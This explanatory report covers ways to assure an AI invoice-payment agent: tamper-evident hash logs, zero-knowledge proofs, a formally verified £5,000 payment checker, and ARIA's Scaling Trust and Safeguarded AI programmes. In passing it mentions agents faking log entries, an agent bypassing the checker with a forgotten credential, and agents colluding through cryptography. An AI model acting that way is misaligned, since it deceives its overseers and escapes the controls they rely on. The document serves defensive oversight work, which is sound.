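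hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ)

Here *H* is the hash function and *hᵢ* is the hash stored with entry *i*. If somebody at the vendor changes the payee in entry 40 of a 1,000-entry log, the recomputed hash of that entry no longer matches the stored one. Each hash depends on the one before it, so the 960 hashes that follow don't match either.

The same person could recalculate all 961 hashes in less than a second. The assurer therefore needs a copy of a later hash from somebody the vendor doesn't control. If the bank saves the latest hash every midnight, nobody can alter yesterday's entries unnoticed, but somebody at the vendor could still rewrite today's. Saving it every hour would shorten that window and take almost no storage, because a typical hash is only 32 bytes.

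The entries that OpenAI's agents faked in July 2026 would have fitted into a valid chain. A log that left out a payment from the start would also have a valid chain. The assurer therefore still needs the bank statements.

### What does it cost to prove a model's computation?

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party show that it carried out a computation correctly without revealing the private data it used. An agent's developer could publish a hash of the model's weights, then attach to every answer a proof that the same model produced it. The assurer wouldn't have to rely on the developer's promise not to switch models, and the developer could keep the weights secret. But the proof doesn't show that the answer is correct. If the model misreads £1,020 as £1,200, the proof will still be valid.

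In February 2026 ARIA judged that this kind of cryptography was not yet practical for many applications, but that people could already use it for small computations or where the stakes justified a large overhead. Language models are a difficult case because they do so much arithmetic, roughly two operations per weight for each token (a word or part of one). A model with 10 billion weights that processes 2,000 tokens for an invoice performs about 40 trillion operations, all of which the proof has to cover, whereas checking that a payment is no more than £5,000 takes one comparison.

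Proofs have no standard price in 2026, because the cost depends on the model, the proof method and the hardware. Suppose the model's work on one invoice costs 1p and a proof takes 10,000 times as much computing. Each proof would then cost £100, and proofs for 1,000 invoices a month would cost £100,000 a month.

The assurer could reduce the cost by having the developer commit to all its answers, then demanding proofs for 50 invoices picked at random. If the developer had used a different model for 10% of the invoices, it would have a 99.5% chance (1 − 0.9⁵⁰) of failing to supply at least one of the proofs. The 50 proofs would cost £5,000 a month at the assumed price, which is still a lot to spend on checking only which model ran.

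### A payment limit the model can't break

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a precise requirement for every possible input. It is practical for the £5,000 limit because the manufacturer can enforce the limit with a small program, here called the checker, that sits between the agent and the bank. The checker sends a payment only if

amount ≤ £5,000 and account ∈ approved list

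The proof goes one request at a time. Before the first request, the checker has sent no payments, so none has broken the rule. Suppose none has broken it after some number of requests, and the agent makes another. If the request fails either condition, the checker sends nothing. If it meets both, the checker sends a payment that obeys the rule. Either way, there is still no payment that breaks the rule, and the same argument applies to every later request. The proof assumes nothing about the model, so it holds even if a hidden instruction has fooled the model or the developer has replaced it.

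This short argument leaves out details that matter in real code, such as how amounts are stored. If the checker stores amounts in pence as a 32-bit signed integer, a common format, it can hold at most £21,474,836.47. In many systems, adding one more penny turns the amount into a large negative number, which passes the check because it is less than £5,000. Few testers would try that exact sum, but a programmer could not complete the proof until the code handled it.

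Passing tests can't rule out a rare failure, but a proof covers every request, including those nobody thought to try. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the computer scientist David Dalrymple gives this as a reason that proof checkers are harder for AI systems to trick than ordinary tests.

Formally verified software has also held up well against attacks. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* cites HACMS, an American defence research programme in which verified components survived sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. One component was seL4, the small core of an operating system. The effort of proving software correct has historically grown steeply with its size, so the manufacturer should keep the checker small.

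Even if the proof is valid, the agent can still make unapproved payments if it can bypass the checker, for example by using a forgotten credential to pay through the bank directly. The proof also assumes that the computer runs the code correctly and that only authorised people can change the approved list. The assurer has to check these assumptions by inspection and testing.

Many bad payments also obey the rule, and a stricter rule could stop only some of them.

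| Bad payment that obeys the rule | What a stricter checker could do |
|---|---|
| Two payments of £4,500 for one £9,000 bill | Add up all payments against each order |
| A second payment of the same £3,000 invoice | Remember which invoices it has paid, though a forger could change the invoice number |
| £2,000 to a forger whose account staff added to the approved list by mistake | Require two people to approve each new account, though both could be fooled |
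| £4,900 to an approved supplier for goods that never arrived | Require a delivery record, though somebody could falsify it |

The £4,900 invoice is the hardest case because a programmer can prove that no payment goes out without a matching order and delivery record, but not that the goods arrived. If a warehouse employee conspires with the supplier and signs for an empty lorry, the payment still meets every condition.

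The checker can still limit how much such fraud costs. With only the £5,000 limit, the worst case is a loss of £5 million a month. If the manufacturer normally pays £800,000 a month, it could add a verified monthly cap of £1 million. The agent then couldn't pay out more than that in any month, however badly it failed. An insurer could use the cap as the maximum monthly loss without knowing anything about the model.

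### Why is it harder to prove things about the model?

A proof that the model never approves a fraudulent invoice would be better, but nobody can write that requirement as a rule about the invoice's text, because a genuine invoice and a fraudulent one can contain exactly the same words.

Some requirements concern only the text a model reads and writes, such as never producing an account number that isn't in the invoice. Even these are very hard to prove for a large model. If the model recognises 100,000 different tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs of 2,000 tokens, so nobody can check them one by one. A proof has to cover them all by reasoning about the model's billions of weights, which no programmer wrote and which don't divide neatly into parts with separate functions.

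Ammann accepts that a direct proof may not be feasible even for a neural network that keeps a power grid stable. She thinks a certificate, a mathematical object that is hard to find but easy to check, is more promising. The classic example is a Lyapunov function, which works like a measure of energy. If engineers can show that it falls at every step, the system will settle into a stable state. An AI system could search for the function, and a small trusted program could check it. This approach suits power grids because equations describe how they behave, but there are no such equations for what a supplier will write to an agent.

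Researchers can also try to prove that individual answers are correct, instead of proving something about the whole model. ARIA's *Funded projects* describes work on "self-proving" models, which learn to produce a checkable proof along with each answer. The invoice agent might prove that the items on an invoice add up to the total, but this wouldn't show that anybody had ordered them.

### Scaling Trust

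ARIA is funding work on several of these problems through two programmes. Scaling Trust, led by Alex Obadia, has nearly £50 million to help agents negotiate with each other, make agreements and verify that the other side has kept them. It leaves making agents more capable or better behaved to others. ARIA believes it can make progress on secure cooperation even with "'stupid' and 'misaligned' agents". Assurance should aim for this, because the manufacturer will have no control over the agents its suppliers use.

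The programme's main event is the Arena, a series of open competitions with a prize fund of several million pounds. According to ARIA's *Scaling Trust* web page, agents will run small businesses in a physical space in the UK. They will trade, make payments and operate machines while rival teams earn rewards for exposing their weaknesses. The organisers will score agents on whether they complete their tasks and follow their security rules, such as not leaking data. ARIA is building the Arena with Andon Labs, BT6 and Amodo Design, and expects to open it in early 2027. The competitions will produce test results rather than proofs, but they could show which cryptographic tools agents can use correctly under attack.

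ARIA lists seven projects for the tools. Martin Kleppmann at Cambridge and Martin Pompéry at the SINE Foundation lead a centre for cryptographic trust infrastructure, and Tariq Elahi's team at Edinburgh is developing an agent that reasons about security. Amanda Prorok, also at Cambridge, is working on watermarks in robots' movements. Samuele Marro's project, Dovetail, automatically designs rules for how agents interact. It follows an exploratory study of whether agents that don't trust each other can negotiate contracts and keep to them, which he describes in *Benchmarking automated mechanism design*.

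Fundamental research has started more slowly. According to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, ARIA expected to fund three research centres and between four and twelve smaller teams through its first call for proposals. It has started with two teams, one of which may be working on self-proving models, and is accepting further applications. Its page on funded projects describes the teams' plans and reports no results yet.

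ARIA also recognises that agents might misuse these cryptographic tools to collude against people. An assurer can't review messages it can't read, so the manufacturer should insist that its agent keep a readable copy of everything it agrees with a supplier's agent.

### Safeguarded AI

Safeguarded AI, which has £59 million, has changed direction more sharply. Its original plan, published in early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical settings with mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build a consensus that people should deploy powerful AI only behind a verified "gatekeeper".

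In November 2025 ARIA explained why it had cancelled an £18 million award for machine learning research. Dalrymple, who then ran the programme, expected ordinary frontier models to gain most of the necessary skills soon, and thought ARIA would probably have rejected every applicant. ARIA moved the money to tools for writing and checking proofs. It later dropped a planned round of projects on physical systems and turned to cyber security. Nora Ammann took over from Dalrymple in spring 2026 and wrote in her new plan in May that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

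These were reasonable responses to fast progress in AI, but they changed what the programme can offer an assurer. It now focuses less on proving that a powerful AI system is safe and more on using AI to prove that other software is secure. This could still help the manufacturer, because such tools should make small, critical programs like a payment checker cheaper to verify.

According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme is funding eight cyber security projects, whose aims range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. ARIA also supports theoretical work, including Alessandro Abate's project at Oxford on the formal certification of agents and Mirco Giacobbe's at Birmingham on mathematical certificates. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists both as active.

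There are still few published results. The programme page gives details for one project, SAILS, which studies how AI could improve the supply of medicines. Its team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of supply chains and identified promising uses for AI. This is useful preparation, but not evidence that a verified system works better in practice.

Stronger evidence may come from the cyber security work. In a continuing call for proposals, ARIA asks teams to build critical software with machine-checked proofs in eight-week cycles, and a separate team will attack each system. Awards are £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team, according to Innovate UK Business Connect. The attackers may find few errors in the proofs but discover that an assumption was wrong, which would be just as valuable to know. The programme ends in late 2027, which leaves about a year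 for this work.

### Can anyone define harm precisely enough?

Sceptics doubt that anybody can specify real-world harm well enough for a proof to be worth much. A proof covers only what is included in a mathematical description of the world. Ammann suggests requirements such as a limit on the probability of a harmful outcome compared with doing nothing. For the invoice agent, somebody would have to decide whether it counts as harm if a late payment leaves a small supplier unable to pay its staff. A checker that blocked every payment would satisfy the £5,000 rule but could put that supplier out of business.

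Ammann accepts much of this. As machines do more of the proving, she expects trust to depend increasingly on the requirements and assumptions, which people will have to examine carefully. The programme also funds research on how the people affected could agree on acceptable risks. A regulator who receives a proof also needs a reason to believe that it applies to the system in use. Attestation could help by showing that the checker on the manufacturer's server has the same hash as the one somebody verified.

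The doubts apply most strongly to a promise that an AI system will never cause harm, and much less to a payment limit, which the manufacturer can state exactly. Proving that limit also reduces the testing needed. Suppose 30 of the test plan's 40 cases on authority concern only the £5,000 limit and the approved list. Once the checker has a proof, the assurer needs just a few runs to confirm that the checker is connected properly. It can use most of the other 300 or so runs on new forged invoices, raising the number of different forgeries from 100 to about 400. If the agent pays none of them, the upper bound on its failure rate falls from 3.0% to about 0.7%, even if repeated runs of the same forgery always give the same result. Writing 300 new forgeries takes longer than repeating old tests, but it tests the agent against the kind of fraud that the checker can't stop.
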